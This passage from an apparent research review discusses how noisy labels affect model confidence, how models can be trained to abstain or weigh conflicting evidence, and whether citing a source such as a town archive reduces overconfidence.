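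The usual corrections for wrong labels are hard to apply here. Some, such as Dawid and Skene's, estimate how often annotators confuse each label with each of the others. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that this requires a fixed set of labels, whereas a wrong answer to an open question can be almost anything.

These results concern accuracy, and the effect on confidence could be quite different. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong at random, and the model can produce the true answers but can't predict which labels are wrong. It learns to assign 80% confidence to answers that are always true, so it is underconfident by 20 points. If the same 20% are wrong because the labels follow the archive, the model learns to give the archive's answers with full confidence. Only 80% of those answers are true, so it is overconfident by 20 points. A dataset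 builder therefore needs to know what caused the errors as well as how many there are. No published experiment seems to have compared the two cases for disputed references.

### Training models to abstain or weigh evidence

Models can learn to abstain more sensibly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for "I don't know" and found that moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, especially in larger models. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained models with about 4 billion parameters to be about as well calibrated as leading ones. But according to Moon, when that project put the threshold in the prompt, it didn't affect the model's decisions.

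Moon's own training was similarly fragile. He used 2,276 trivia questions to train a 7-billion-parameter model to abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered fewer questions at a 30% threshold than at 50%, when it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds got the order right. But an instruction to keep replies short raised the first version's answer rate at a 75% threshold from 1% to over 93%, and had much the same effect on the second.

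Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained models on conflicting documents. The model first wrote down whether each document supported an answer, then classified the conflict using the five categories from CONFLICTS, and finally either answered with citations or declined. The researchers fine-tuned four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 862 examples, used another 81 for validation, and tested on 736 new ones.

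The untrained models had an F1 score of at most 0.429 on declining to answer when the evidence was insufficient, and the trained models scored at least 0.826. With a 40-word prompt, training raised the share of claims that were both cited and supported from at most 0.11 to between 0.86 and 0.88. Training on the final answers alone gave worse results on every measure with that prompt, so the written steps seem to help.

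This is good evidence that a few hundred examples can teach a model to notice when documents don't support an answer, but weaker evidence about confidence in disputed facts. The training labels came from a weighted vote among language models, and each document's quality label came from its web address, which is in effect a ranking of sources. Human reviewers agreed with the vote on 92% of 100 sampled documents, but agreement about what a document supports doesn't show that the document is true.

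### "According to the official record"

Defenders of a fixed ranking can argue that most people want one usable answer. Someone filling in a form about the town needs a year, and a list of sources may not help. Yona and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that users prefer decisive answers and see constant hedging as incompetence. They reply that a model can flag one doubtful date without hedging everything.

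Hedging can also be useless or misleading. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so users could infer little from the absence of a hedge. When questions left out necessary context, only 27 of 471 answers stated an assumption or noted the gap first. *MARO* (2026), which tests models on questions about Korean policy reports, found that one system often admitted that evidence was missing and then gave a nearby figure, such as one for the wrong year, which can mislead a reader as much as a confident error.

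If the precedence rule is stated, the model can instead reply, "According to the town's archive, 1840." An answer in this form is true on all 100 disputed items because it describes what the archive contains. Read literally, it removes the overconfidence.

But most readers want to know when the town was founded, so they have to decide how much to trust the archive. Suppose the test also has 900 undisputed questions, and the archive is right on 99% of those. It is then right on 971 of 1,000 questions overall. A reader who knows this record would be about 97% confident in every answer from the archive, including the disputed ones, where it is right only 80% of the time. Naming the source therefore reduces overconfidence on the disputed questions from 20 points to 17.

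An answer that mentions the disagreement tells the reader more than one that doesn't. "1840, according to the town's archive, though the national gazetteer gives 1842" still gives one usable answer, but also shows that the date is disputed. A reader who knows the archive's record in disputes can then lower their confidence to 80%. No published study seems to have tested how readers interpret either kind of answer.

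Naming the source may not affect the model's own reasoning either. If the model goes on to plan the town's bicentennial for 2040, it has treated the archive's year as certain, and it may have dropped the phrase "according to the archive". The grader may not encourage the phrase, since a grader that ignores linguistic cues gives the same reward with or without it. Mishra and colleagues' measure of whether an answer reaches the right conclusion gives no credit for merely attributing that conclusion to a source.

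A developer who wants the model to learn that the archive is right 80% of the time has to measure that figure. Checking 100 disputed items against outside evidence would give the archive's accuracy to within about eight points. The sample should come from the same kind of dispute, because confidence estimates that are accurate on one set of questions can be inaccurate on another. When Moon adjusted models' confidence using one set of trivia questions and applied the result to another, with a threshold of 75%, the models did worse than if they had never answered.
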